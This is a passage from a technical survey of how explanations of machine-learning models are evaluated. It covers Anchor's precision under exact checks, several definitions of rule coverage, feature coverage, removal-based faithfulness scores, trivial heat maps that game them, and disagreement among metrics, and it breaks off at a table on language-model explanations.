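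Exact counting is easy for decision trees because every input follows exactly one path. Izza and colleagues used such counts to measure the precision of Anchor's rules on seven datasets, with up to 500 cases from each and Anchor's usual target of 95%. When Anchor sampled from the training data, average precision ranged from 32% to 77%. This comparison is unfair to Anchor, because its target applies to realistic data, while the count gives every possible input equal weight.

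Izza and colleagues therefore also ran Anchor on uniformly sampled data, to match the count. Average precision still ranged from 32% to 97% and reached 95% on only one of the seven datasets. This is stronger evidence against Anchor than the 2019 percentages, because Anchor fell short of its own target even when the sampling and the count used nearly the same distribution. The match wasn't exact because, as they note, Anchor's code can generate samples from outside the distribution it receives. The smallest probabilistic explanations with δ = 0.95 had average precisions of at least 96% on all seven datasets and were shorter than Anchor's rules on six.

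The relaxation can also shorten explanations a lot. On a dataset of spam emails, the smallest explanations had 7.4 conditions on average when they had to guarantee the prediction, 3.7 when δ was 0.95 and 2.4 when it was 0.90.

### Counterexamples that cannot occur

The 29 combinations on which the pit viper rule fails include impossible animals, with feathers, six legs and no backbone. A defender of Anchor can argue that a rule about real animals need not hold for impossible ones. The same objection applies to heartbeats, because a solver's counterexample may be a signal that no heart could produce. But the toad is a real animal, so the objection doesn't cover every counterexample.

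Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) tested how much the objection matters in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They mined rules that link features and have no exceptions in the training data. In the income data, for instance, anyone listed as a husband is also listed as married. They then checked explanations again, counting only counterexamples that obey all the mined rules. They used 62 versions of 24 datasets and three types of model: decision lists (if-then rules applied in order), boosted trees, and binarized neural networks (simplified networks that can be written as logical formulas). The table shows the average share of explanations that passed the check.

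| Explainer | Model | All inputs allowed | Inputs that obey the mined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Decision lists | 6.1% | 31.1% |
| LIME | Boosted trees | 38.3% | 60.6% |
| LIME | Neural networks | 8.2% | 47.9% |
| SHAP | Decision lists | 49.5% | 91.7% |
| SHAP | Boosted trees | 72.9% | 93.8% |
| SHAP | Neural networks | 58.9% | 95.0% |
| Anchor | Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Anchor | Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
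| Anchor | Neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

About two thirds of Anchor's failures disappeared for each type of model, so the objection is largely right. But more than a quarter of Anchor's explanations still had a counterexample.

SHAP leads partly because its explanations are longer. Yu and colleagues counted every feature whose attribution supported the prediction, and a long list of fixed features is more likely to guarantee a prediction than a short one. Most of the correct explanations from all three explainers included features that weren't needed to guarantee the prediction. Length can't be the whole reason, though, since Yu and colleagues treated LIME's attributions the same way and LIME did much worse.

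The mined rules are also imperfect. Each dataset had about 2,000 of them, and on average each rule was wrong for just under 1% of unseen cases. At those rates, an average unseen case would break about 18 rules, although a few unusual cases may account for most of the violations. The filter can therefore remove counterexamples that do occur, which makes the explainers look better than they are. It can also leave in impossible inputs that none of the mined rules exclude, which makes the explainers look worse.

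Marques-Silva acknowledges the improvement but still advises against these explainers where errors could be catastrophic. A rule with rare exceptions may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict the model's usual behavior. Unrealistic inputs matter more if a broken sensor or an attacker could produce them.

Excluding impossible inputs also makes guaranteed explanations shorter, because they no longer have to rule out cases that never arise. For neural networks trained on the income data, the average size of the smallest explanations fell from 7.5 features to 3.0.

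### Words that the model ignores

A rule can also include features that the model doesn't use. None of the seven trees in the animal example checks for hair or teeth, yet Anchor's rule for the pit viper includes both.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) examined this problem for text in *A Sea of Words*. They proved that an idealized Anchor, which compares all possible rules and knows the exact precision of each, never names a word the model ignores, although the default version of the released software can name such words.

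By default, the released Anchor software makes altered copies of a text in which each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder. Suppose a model calls a review positive whenever it contains "good", and a review contains "good" five times. A copy has only a 1/32 chance of losing all five, so about 97% of copies stay positive even if the rule is the single word "food". That rule passes the 0.95 threshold although the model ignores "food". The rule "good" has a precision of 100%, and the idealized Anchor would prefer it because it chooses the most precise of the shortest qualifying rules. The released software skips that step. Lopardo and colleagues note that when a model is very confident, many rules qualify and the software in effect picks one at random.

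Repetition can also make Anchor omit a word that the model needs. Lopardo and colleagues built a model that classifies a review as positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and ran Anchor 100 times on each of two reviews. Anchor usually included "very" in the rule when the word appeared four times, but usually left it out when it appeared five times. The fifth copy lowered the chance of losing every "very" from 1/16 to 1/32, which is below Anchor's tolerance of 0.05.

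### Larger models

The solver studies from 2019 and 2022 covered tree models, decision lists and small neural networks. The largest networks Yu and colleagues tested had hidden layers of only 64, 32, 24 and 2 units. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) write that solver-based methods are still hard to scale to state-of-the-art models.

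They work with much larger image classifiers (CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19) by replacing pixels with a vocabulary of 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" or "forest". An explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction no matter which other concepts they erase from the model's internal representation of the image. For some pictures of ships, the concept "harbour" is enough to preserve the prediction.

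Testing every possible selection of 300 concepts is infeasible, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never changes the model's original prediction. Under this assumption, one test with all the other concepts erased is enough. They support the assumption with experiments but do not prove it, and the guarantee depends on it. The guarantee is also narrower than a solver's, because it covers altered versions of one image rather than all possible images.

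The method can also return very many explanations. For satellite images of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, one version of the search found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets of concepts per image.

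## Coverage, the share of cases that match a rule

PHAR computes a rule's coverage from the same test cases as its confidence:

> COV(R) = |S(R)| / N

Here S(R) is again the set of test cases that match rule R, and N is the number of test cases. If 40 of 1,000 test recordings meet all of a rule's conditions, its coverage is 0.04, whatever the model predicts for them. A rule should at least match the case it explains, so its coverage should be at least 1/N. This makes the score coarse on small test sets. PHAR penalizes rules with a coverage below 1%, but in a test set of 50 recordings, a rule that matches only its own recording has a coverage of 2% and is not penalized.

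### Which cases to count

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor's coverage over altered cases:

> cov(A) = E[A(z)], with z drawn from D

A(z) is 1 if the altered case z meets the rule's conditions and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the distribution of altered cases when nothing is held fixed. How much this differs from PHAR's coverage depends on how the software alters the cases. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues draw rows from a validation set, so an anchor's coverage is close to the share of real cases that match. For text, the two can differ widely. By default, the software replaces each word with a probability of 50%, so a rule with the two words "not" and "bad" matches about a quarter of the altered sentences, and a rule with three words matches about an eighth. Coverage calculated this way depends almost entirely on the number of words in the rule, however rare those words are in real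 reviews.

In their experiments on tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues measured coverage on test cases, as PHAR does. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts rules from ensembles of decision trees, uses the training data instead. A rule can match several training cases even if it matches no test cases.

Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024), in *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, use a definition from rule induction, the branch of machine learning that builds classifiers out of rules. They define coverage as the number of matching cases in the rule's class divided by the number of all cases in that class. Suppose the model classifies 300 of the 1,000 recordings as abnormal, including 38 of the 40 that match the rule. The rule's coverage is 4% by PHAR's definition and 38/300, or 12.7%, by this one. The class-based figure equals PHAR's coverage times confidence, divided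 by the share of cases in the class, so it doesn't measure breadth independently of confidence.

### More conditions, fewer cases

Adding a condition with "and" never raises a rule's coverage, because every case that matches the longer rule also matches the shorter one. Widening an interval in a rule never lowers its coverage. For example, every value between 0.7 and 2.0 also lies between 0.5 and 2.5. Both facts hold for any model and dataset.

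Adding conditions to a rule can't raise its coverage, and Anchor uses this fact to shorten its search. Once it has found a qualifying rule that matches, say, 10% of the altered cases, it discards every unfinished rule that matches fewer. PHAR has a method called "union" for fusing rules, which can either raise or lower coverage. It takes the widest range for each feature that appears in several rules, which can raise coverage, but it also adds the conditions on features that appear in only one rule, which can lower it.

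The longest and shortest possible rules mark the two extremes. A rule without conditions matches every case, so its coverage is 1 and its confidence is simply the frequency of its class. A rule that fixes every feature at its recorded value matches only the explained case (and any exact copies), so its confidence is 1 and its coverage is 1/N. With the 1,000 recordings from above, the rules in between might look like this:

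| Conditions | Matching cases | Called abnormal | Coverage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Step 3 between 0.7 and 2.0 | 150 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Also step 5 between −1.2 and 0.1 | 40 | 38 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| All six steps at their recorded values | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

On a graph with coverage on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis, these rules form a curve that climbs from the lower right to the upper left. Making a rule longer always lowers its coverage, and a badly chosen condition can also lower its confidence, which puts the rule below the curve. A rule that scores lower than another on both measures is worse, but for two rules on the curve, the scores alone don't determine which is better. That depends on how much confidence a given gain in coverage is worth. Anchor fixes the required confidence in advance and then looks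 for the broadest rule that reaches it.

Anchor sometimes returns the empty rule, which has no conditions. If 97% of altered cases get the same prediction anyway, the empty rule passes the 0.95 threshold, and no other rule can have higher coverage. The software company Seldon, which distributes a version of Anchor, tells users to expect this with very imbalanced data. An empty rule means that the prediction hardly depends on any particular feature, at least among the altered cases that Anchor tried. PHAR would treat the same result as a failure, because it gives an empty rule a combined score of zero.

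In a textbook chapter on Anchor, Goerke and Lang discuss this problem using medical data in which few patients have cervical cancer. They build a smaller dataset in which most patients do have cancer and draw the altered cases from that. The predictions then vary more, and Anchor can find the features that matter. But coverage is now measured on the smaller dataset, and a rule that matches much of it may match few patients in the original one.

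### Broad rules, narrow rules and faithfulness

A narrow rule can describe a model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom an income model classifies as high-income with a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to his record reverses the prediction, so Anchor's rule has nine conditions, on a record with twelve features, and applies to very few other people. A broader rule would have been wrong, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that the narrow one gives little insight beyond showing that the man is near the model's decision boundary. They suggest that LIME's weights may be more helpful in such cases.

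A rule can also be narrow because it includes unnecessary conditions, as many did in the exact checks. Coverage is equally low in both cases, so it doesn't show why a rule is narrow.

Coverage also depends heavily on the model and the data. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, anchors for a simple model (logistic regression) had an average coverage of 28.6% on loan data and 6.8% on reoffending data. For a neural network trained on the reoffending data, the average was 1.1%, barely above the level at which PHAR starts to penalize rules. The explainer and its settings were the same throughout, so these differences don't reflect its quality. Comparing explainers by average coverage is fair only if they explain the same model on the same cases.

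High coverage is not good evidence of faithfulness either. A rule for a very common class can match most of the test set with high confidence even if the model ignores the rule's feature. Lift corrects for this problem. But a broad rule can also reveal a real flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues used a photo of a dog to test a model that answers questions about pictures. Anchor's rule for one answer was that the model says "dog" whenever the question contains "What", and the model did give that answer even to a question about the floor.

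### From single rules to sets of rules

Sets of rules with the same average coverage can differ in joint coverage, the share of cases that match at least one rule. Suppose ten rules each match 20 of 100 cases, so their average coverage is 0.2. If all ten match the same 20 cases, their joint coverage is also 0.2. If every case matches two of the rules, joint coverage is 1.0. If the rules match cases independently of one another, the expected joint coverage is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. In general, joint coverage lies between the coverage of the broadest rule and the sum of all the coverages (or 1, if the sum is larger).

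Coverage matters to anyone who wants to understand a model from a few explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues choose their rules, called anchors, with a greedy method that repeatedly adds the rule matching the most cases not yet covered. This method is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible choice of the same number of rules. For boosted trees trained on the reoffending data, a randomly chosen anchor covered 4.8% of test cases on average, while ten anchors chosen greedily covered about 50% together. Ten anchors of average coverage could cover at most 48% even without overlap, so the chosen ones were probably broader than average and overlapped little.

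Two rules in a set can also contradict each other by matching the same case but predicting different classes. High confidence limits how often this happens, because the model gives each case only one class, so at least one of the two rules is wrong about every case they share. A rule with a coverage of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.95 is wrong about 1% of all cases, so two such rules for different classes can share at most 2% of all cases.

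If the rules are the classifier and together cover few cases, most people get no decision that an expert could check. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) calls this the high accuracy-low coverage problem, because recent algorithms produce compact and very accurate sets of rules that often cover less than 10% of cases. Older algorithms, such as the one Kozielski and colleagues build on, keep adding rules until they have covered nearly the whole dataset, and can produce too many rules for anyone to read.

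### ExSum: coverage counted in words

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, apply coverage to the conclusions that people draw from attributions. In one movie review, SHAP gives the word "memorable" an attribution of 0.479. A reader might conclude that the model always gives strongly positive words that much weight. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a rule that can be tested: any word more positive than "memorable", according to sentiment scores supplied with the dataset, has an attribution between 0.479 and 1. They give such a rule three scores:

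- **Coverage** is the share of all words to which the rule applies. The unit is a word within a text, not a whole case as in PHAR.
- **Validity** is the share of those words whose attribution really falls in the stated range. It corresponds to confidence.
- **Sharpness** is the probability that the attribution of a random word falls outside the range. It is high when the rule makes a specific claim.

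The rule about positive words has a coverage of 1.6%, a validity of 3.1% and a sharpness of 99.8%, so it is specific but almost always wrong. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 leaves coverage unchanged and raises validity to 90.4%, but lowers sharpness to 28.6%. A random word would fall in that range 71.4% of the time, so the new rule means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

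PHAR has no score like sharpness. The closest equivalent would be the share of cases outside the rule's class, because a common class is easy to predict correctly, just as a wide range is.

A set of ExSum rules can always reach 100% coverage with a catch-all rule, which applies to every word that the other rules leave out. Adding this rule does not lower validity if its range of attributions is wide enough. For example, a range of −1 to 1, the full scale, makes the rule always valid but gives it a sharpness of about zero. Full coverage therefore means only that every word falls under some rule, which may be uninformative.

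Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules for the sentiment model, aiming for 90% validity. One of them, for words without sentiment, in effect covers every word the other rules miss. On new sentences, the set has 100% coverage, 89.4% validity and 26.2% sharpness. They call this a crude understanding of the model, because random attributions would be valid about 75% of the time. The sharpest rule, for strongly negative adjectives, covers 3.2% of words, while the much less sharp rule for stop words such as "the" and "of" covers 47.5%.

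Coverage can also shrink on new data. For a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, Zhou and colleagues compared 11 handwritten rules with more than 2,000 automatic ones, one per word. The automatic rules covered every word in the texts used to write them but only 82.3% of the words in new texts, while the handwritten rules still covered 100%.

### Coverage by concepts

*MiSS* (2026) explains models that classify three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points, using concepts rather than raw features. An explanation is a small selection of concepts that is sufficient for the prediction, and its coverage is the share of test selections that contain all of those concepts. As with Anchor's altered sentences, this counts artificial variants rather than other real objects. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of shapes, *MiSS* had higher precision than Anchor and the other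 rule-based methods but lower coverage than Anchor, which fits the usual trade-off between precision and coverage.

Canizales and colleagues measure coverage on real images, but only those that show one behavior of the model, such as all the ships it classifies correctly. The "individual coverage" of an explanation is the share of these images to which it applies. "Maximum coverage@K" is the number of images that the best K explanations cover jointly, estimated with a greedy method like Ribeiro and colleagues'. For each of the four behaviors in their main results, at least one of the methods for erasing concepts let five or fewer explanations cover every image. This result is less surprising because each image can have hundreds of valid explanations, which makes it easy to find some that many images share. Canizales and colleagues also left out images for which even the full list of concepts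 failed to preserve the prediction.

As with rules, explanations with one or two concepts generally covered more images than longer ones. When Canizales and colleagues pooled images from several behaviors, the coverage of individual explanations dropped sharply. They take this as a sign that the explanations are specific to a behavior. This is reasonable, because an explanation that applied equally well to all the behaviors would have kept its coverage.

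Some of the explanations with the highest coverage make little sense, however. The top five for satellite images of annual crops included "fairy" and "coal", and one for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The model may rely on something odd that these images have in common. The translation between the model's internal representation and the vocabulary of concepts may also be faulty, and an error that affects all images of crops would produce high coverage too.

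## Feature coverage, the share of relevant features an explanation names

Feature coverage counts features instead of cases:

> feature coverage = relevant features named / all relevant features

Many papers call feature coverage "recall". Suppose a model's prediction for a recording with 60 time steps depends on steps 3, 4 and 8, and a rule explaining the prediction has conditions on steps 3 and 5. The rule names one of the three relevant steps, so its feature coverage is 1/3.

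An explanation can always reach a feature coverage of 1 by naming every feature, so coverage needs to be reported with feature precision, the share of the named features that are relevant. (Anchor's precision is instead a share of altered cases.) The rule above has a feature precision of 1/2. A rule with conditions on all 60 steps has a feature coverage of 1 but a feature precision of 3/60, or 5%.

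Both scores depend only on which features the explanation names. If the rule required a low value at step 3 and the model needed a high one, neither score would change. The scores also don't measure how features work together. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the example of a fact-checking model that compares a claim with a piece of evidence, both containing the name "Rodney". A list of important words can include the name without showing that the match between the two texts supports the verdict.

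### A perfect rule about the wrong feature

Suppose a hospital's model raises an alarm whenever a patient's temperature in Celsius (feature A) is above 38. The records also contain the temperature in Fahrenheit (feature B), which the model ignores. An explainer returns the rule "if B is above 100.4, then the model raises an alarm". Of 200 test patients, 30 match the rule, and the model raises an alarm for all 30.

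The rule's confidence is 1.00, its coverage of cases is 0.15 and its lift is 6.7. Its feature coverage is 0, because the only relevant feature is A and the rule doesn't name it. Testing more patients wouldn't reveal the mistake, because B always changes with A.

The rule is as good as the truth for someone who only wants to predict the alarm, but it fails when one of the two features changes without the other. If a nurse corrects a typing error in the Fahrenheit column, the alarm will stay on. An auditor who wants the model to stop using temperature will delete the wrong column.

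SHAP's attribution in this example depends on how it fills in missing features. If it fills in A with values that fit the known B, B alone determines the prediction, and A and B each get half the credit. If it fills in A with values from random patients, B gets none. A list of both features would have a feature coverage of 1 and a feature precision of 1/2.

Calculating feature coverage requires a list of the features the model really uses. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that making this list requires knowing the model's internal reasoning, which the explainer is supposed to supply. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing the relevant features in advance, by asking people which features matter, or by altering the input and seeing how the model's output changes.

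### Planted answers

The clearest test uses a hand-built model, because its relevant features are known for certain. Lopardo and colleagues' review classifier needed both "very" and "good", so a rule that named only "good" had a feature coverage of 1/2. However, hand-built models are much simpler than the models people want explained.

Moustafa's *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* tests explainers on artificial datasets whose relevant features are known in advance. Each dataset has 10,000 cases with 48 features, and known formulas that use between one and ten of those features set the labels. Moustafa records which features produced each label, then trains an ordinary model, such as a random forest, on the data. The feature coverage of an explanation is the share of the recorded features that it names.

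This assumes that the model has learned the formulas. Moustafa trained models on 4,082 datasets and kept 11 that range from the worst model performance to the best. On the hardest datasets, the model has probably missed part of the formula or found a substitute for it. A faithful explanation would then lose points for describing what the model actually does. The first results, which compare LIME and Anchor, are preliminary, and their scores are unpublished.

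Moustafa pairs feature coverage with "conciseness", which the paper describes inconsistently, as both the share of named features that are relevant and 1 minus the false positive rate. Suppose 2 of the 48 features are relevant and an explanation names 10, including both. The first measure gives 2/10, or 0.20. The second gives 1 − 8/46, or 0.83, because the explanation names 8 of the 46 irrelevant features. When there are many irrelevant features, the second measure can give a high conciseness score to an explanation that names mostly irrelevant ones.

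A dataset can also be built so that few features other than the intended ones predict the class. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes had the same mix of backgrounds, so the background gave no clue to the class. The models still classified about 99% of the test images correctly, so they must have used the shape, but they may not have used all of it. A model could tell a triangle from a circle by its corners, and an accurate heat map that highlighted only the corners would then cover only part of the planted answer, which is the whole shape.

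For language models, researchers can make a known edit and check whether an explainer finds it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for a language model's internal features, using 100 pairs of inputs that differ by one removal or one insertion. The score is the chance that an explainer ranks an edited feature above another feature chosen at random, so guessing gives 0.50. SHAP and the alternatives scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on removals and between 0.61 and 0.79 on insertions. The test was noisy, as the signal it measured moved in the expected direction for only 77% of the removals and 70% of the insertions. But noise alone doesn't explain the failure on removals, since scores were higher on insertions even though their signal was noisier.

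### Evidence marked by people

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. The features are words, and an explanation's feature coverage is the share of marked words it names.

Annotators often stop once they have marked enough evidence to support a decision. If a review contains six negative sentences and the annotator marked two, an explanation that names only the other four has a feature coverage of 0. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence for at least part of some test sets, and they warn that recall is a noisy measure on datasets without complete markings.

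Annotators also disagree. For yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, three people marked each document, and the majority decided which words counted. The average annotator named 73% of the majority's words, and 65% of the words the annotator named were also the majority's. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority. An explainer with a coverage of 0.73 on this dataset would match the average annotator.

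The larger assumption behind feature coverage is that the model uses the same evidence that people do. DeYoung and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with human markings measures only plausibility. LIME's list, which included "Posting" and "Host", would score 0 for feature coverage, although it exposed a real flaw in the newsgroup classifier.

### Tests that remove or keep features

Removal tests need neither a planted answer nor annotators. They change the input and measure what happens to p, the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted. DeYoung and colleagues use two such scores for the set of words that an explanation names:

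> sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(named words only)
>
> comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without the named words)

A good explanation has a low sufficiency score, because the named words alone preserve the prediction, and a high comprehensiveness score, because removing them weakens it. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better. Dasgupta and colleagues use "sufficiency" for a different quantity, which they calculate without altering any cases.

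An invented model illustrates how the scores relate to feature coverage. It starts every movie review at a 10% chance of being positive, adds 50 percentage points if the review contains "superb", "brilliant" or both, and adds 30 for "funny". A review with all three words gets 90%, and all three are relevant features.

| Words named | Feature coverage | p, named words only | Sufficiency | p, without named words | Comprehensiveness |
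|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| funny | 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| superb, brilliant | 2/3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| all three | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

"Superb" and "funny" have the same feature coverage, but "superb" scores better on sufficiency and "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness. Removing "superb" has no effect because "brilliant" takes its place. An investigator who removed one word at a time would conclude that neither "superb" nor "brilliant" is relevant. A removal test therefore can't replace a list of relevant features when the model has a backup feature.

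Human markings don't reliably do well on these scores either. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) tested human-marked evidence on models from logistic regression to the language model RoBERTa. It points out that researchers treat human markings as the gold standard, even though explanations that resemble them may have poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

For images, the usual explanation is a heat map with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Multiplying the image by the map darkens the pixels that the map treats as unimportant. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, describe two common scores, where y is the model's probability for the class on the full image, o is its probability on the darkened image, and N is the number of images:

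> average drop = 100 · (1/N) · Σ max(0, y − o) / y
>
> average increase = 100 · (number of images with o > y) / N

The average drop is closely related to sufficiency. It takes the loss in probability on each image as a percentage of the original probability, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results. The average increase is the percentage of images on which the probability rises. If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6 on one image and rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on another, the drops are 25% and 0%, so the average drop is 12.5% and the average increase is 50%. A low average drop and a high average increase are supposed to indicate a good map.

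### Altered inputs unlike the training data

Removal tests are based on the assumption that the model's output changes because information is gone. But the output may also change because the altered input is unlike anything in the model's training data. A photo with black patches is as unrealistic as some of Anchor's altered heartbeats.

Removing a pixel also means replacing it, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) studied this with Deletion, a test that replaces pixels in order of importance and tracks how fast the model's score for the class falls. They ranked more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 images, with replacements including black pixels, average colors and random noise. The ranking changed a great deal with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favors a particular explainer.

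Even for a linear model, the best explainer can depend on how the features are changed. Suppose a model adds the first feature to three times the second, and the features have the values 10 and 1. Setting the first feature to zero changes the output by 10, and setting the second to zero changes it by 3, so the first matters more. Adding random noise with an average of 0.5 to each feature changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more. Explainers that multiply each weight by the feature's value are optimal when features are set to zero, and explainers that use the weights alone are optimal when noise is added.

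Insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and adds the important pixels back, gave much more stable rankings. But 80% of its score came from steps where the images were still far from anything in the training data. An explainer can therefore do well by quickly making the image more like the training data, so stability is a poor argument for the test. Picard and colleagues found that no existing replacement both removed the information and kept the image reasonably normal. They generated a new replacement for each model, which improved the trade-off.

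Scores for text explanations have the same weakness, and model developers can exploit it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly raised sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing a model's predictions or explanations on normal test texts. The named words alone, the text without them and the full text look so different that a model can respond differently to each. A developer can therefore improve the scores by changing only how the model responds to the incomplete texts, which it never receives in use.

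### Trivial explanations that score well

Poppi and colleagues used a heat map they called Fake-CAM to show how little a good average drop can mean. (Class activation mapping, or CAM, is a family of methods that build heat maps from a network's internal activations.) Fake-CAM is 1 at every pixel except the top left one, which is 0. It is the same for every image and model, and it names practically every pixel as relevant. Poppi and colleagues tested it against real methods on 50,000 photos. The table compares Fake-CAM with Score-CAM, the best real method, on two of the six networks.

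| Network | Heat map | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 |
| VGG-16 | Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 |
| ResNet-50 | Score-CAM | 8.61 | 46.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Fake-CAM | 0.38 | 47.54 |

Fake-CAM had the lowest average drop on all six networks and the highest average increase on four of them. The paper reports that it beat the real methods on both scores everywhere, but Score-CAM had the higher average increase on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101. Blacking out one corner pixel leaves the probability almost unchanged, so the average drop is tiny. The probability also rises about as often as it falls, and average increase counts every rise, however small. But Fake-CAM had the worst score on every network for deletion, which depends on the order of the pixels.

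Their remedy, ADCC, combines the average drop with two other properties. Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights everything has a complexity of 1. Coherency is high if the method produces the same map again when it explains the darkened image. With all three on a scale from 0 to 1,

> ADCC = 3 / [1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop)]

Fake-CAM's complexity of almost 1 pushes its ADCC down to nearly zero.

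Another trivial map scores well on ADCC. Domeniconi and colleagues tested a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels, which just dims the whole picture. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because the map never changes. If dimming lowers the probability by 10%, its ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1.11), or 0.73. Real methods scored between 0.70 and 0.77 on ResNet-18 in Poppi and colleagues' tests. Domeniconi and colleagues found that the dimming map's average drop and ADCC were comparable to those of real methods on 1,000 photos and four networks.

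They replaced the average drop in ADCC with ROAD, a test that blends removed pixels into their surroundings and compares the effect of removing the most important pixels with that of removing the least important. Both trivial maps then scored poorly. Of all the scores they tried on the images with planted shapes, the new combination had the highest correlation with the known answers and the average drop had the lowest. The average drop is still used. *JAFAR* (2025), for instance, reports it with the average increase and ADCC.

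Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also favor longer explanations. In the movie review example, both scores were best when the explanation named all three words, and adding a fourth word that the model ignores would not have changed either score. Comparisons are therefore fair only between explanations of the same length.

### How often the scores conflict

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) measured such conflicts on a large scale in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 20 scores to 17 explainers on photos, 3D medical scans and point clouds. Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness, nearly all by altering the input. The rest measure how stable and simple the explanations are.

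They ranked the explainers by each score and tested whether an explainer's ranks varied less than random ranks would. For four explainers, including Score-CAM and a method that hides one part of the image after another, the scores agreed better than chance in only about 27% of image cases. LRP Attention, an explainer for transformer networks, ranked first of 17 on three of the faithfulness scores and last on another. A researcher who reported only one of these scores could have presented it as the best or the worst method.

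Other explainers mostly ranked similarly across the scores, though those rankings could be poor. On images, Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, ranked between 8th and 17th on the eleven faithfulness scores, and LIME ranked between 9th and 17th. LIME did much better on point clouds, ranking between 1st and 8th of 14. Rankings can change this much between data types, and LATEC contains no time series, so applying its rankings to heartbeats is risky.

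Klein and colleagues recommend using many scores and reporting both the average rank and the spread. This protects against a lucky choice of score, but an average of scores that test different things is hard to interpret. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the scores conflict because they test different claims. They prove that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, as happens with "superb" and "funny". Each can also conflict with infidelity, which is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how much the output will change when the input changes.

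On their account, the choice between scores must depend on the explanation's purpose. US lenders who reject an applicant must state the principal reasons. Suppose a model rejects anyone with a low income or a short credit history, and an applicant has both. A letter that names only the income passes a sufficiency test, because a low income is enough for a rejection. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because an applicant who finds a better job and reapplies will still be rejected for the short credit history. If the letter is meant to help people qualify, comprehensiveness is the more relevant score. Shanklin and colleagues examined a bank's proposed procedure for choosing the reasons, and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices but did not settle others.

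"Relevant" can mean relevant to the model's output or relevant to the task. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) uses models that detect sick chickens from farm recordings. Equally accurate models can rely on different sounds, and some may rely on the hum of the ventilation. For a model that does, removing the hum lowers its probability, so an explanation that names the hum passes a removal test. Madabushi and colleagues regard this as a defect of removal tests, but the explanation is faithful to the model, and the defect is the model's reliance on the hum.

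The paper's own score identifies sounds that several models agree on, then shifts each model's map in time by a random amount. The shift removes agreement about a brief call but not about a constant hum, so the score keeps only the brief sounds. The resulting list is closer to the sounds that matter for the disease than to the sounds one model uses. Feature coverage measured against that list would be low for a faithful explanation of a bad model.

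### Words and facts in language-model explanations

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Such an explanation has no attributions, but a program can still check which words of the input it mentions. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 classify about 100,000 texts and explain each answer. The relevant words came from two much simpler models, which add up a weight for each word. For every text, Patil selected up to five words that counted most for the predicted class and up to five that counted most against it, and then calculated the feature coverage of each group:

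> supporting coverage = supporting words mentioned / supporting words selected
>
> contradicting coverage = contradicting words mentioned / contradicting words selected

The table gives the averages when logistic regression supplied the words.

| Texts | Supporting, right answers | Supporting, wrong answers | Contradicting, right answers | Contradicting, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
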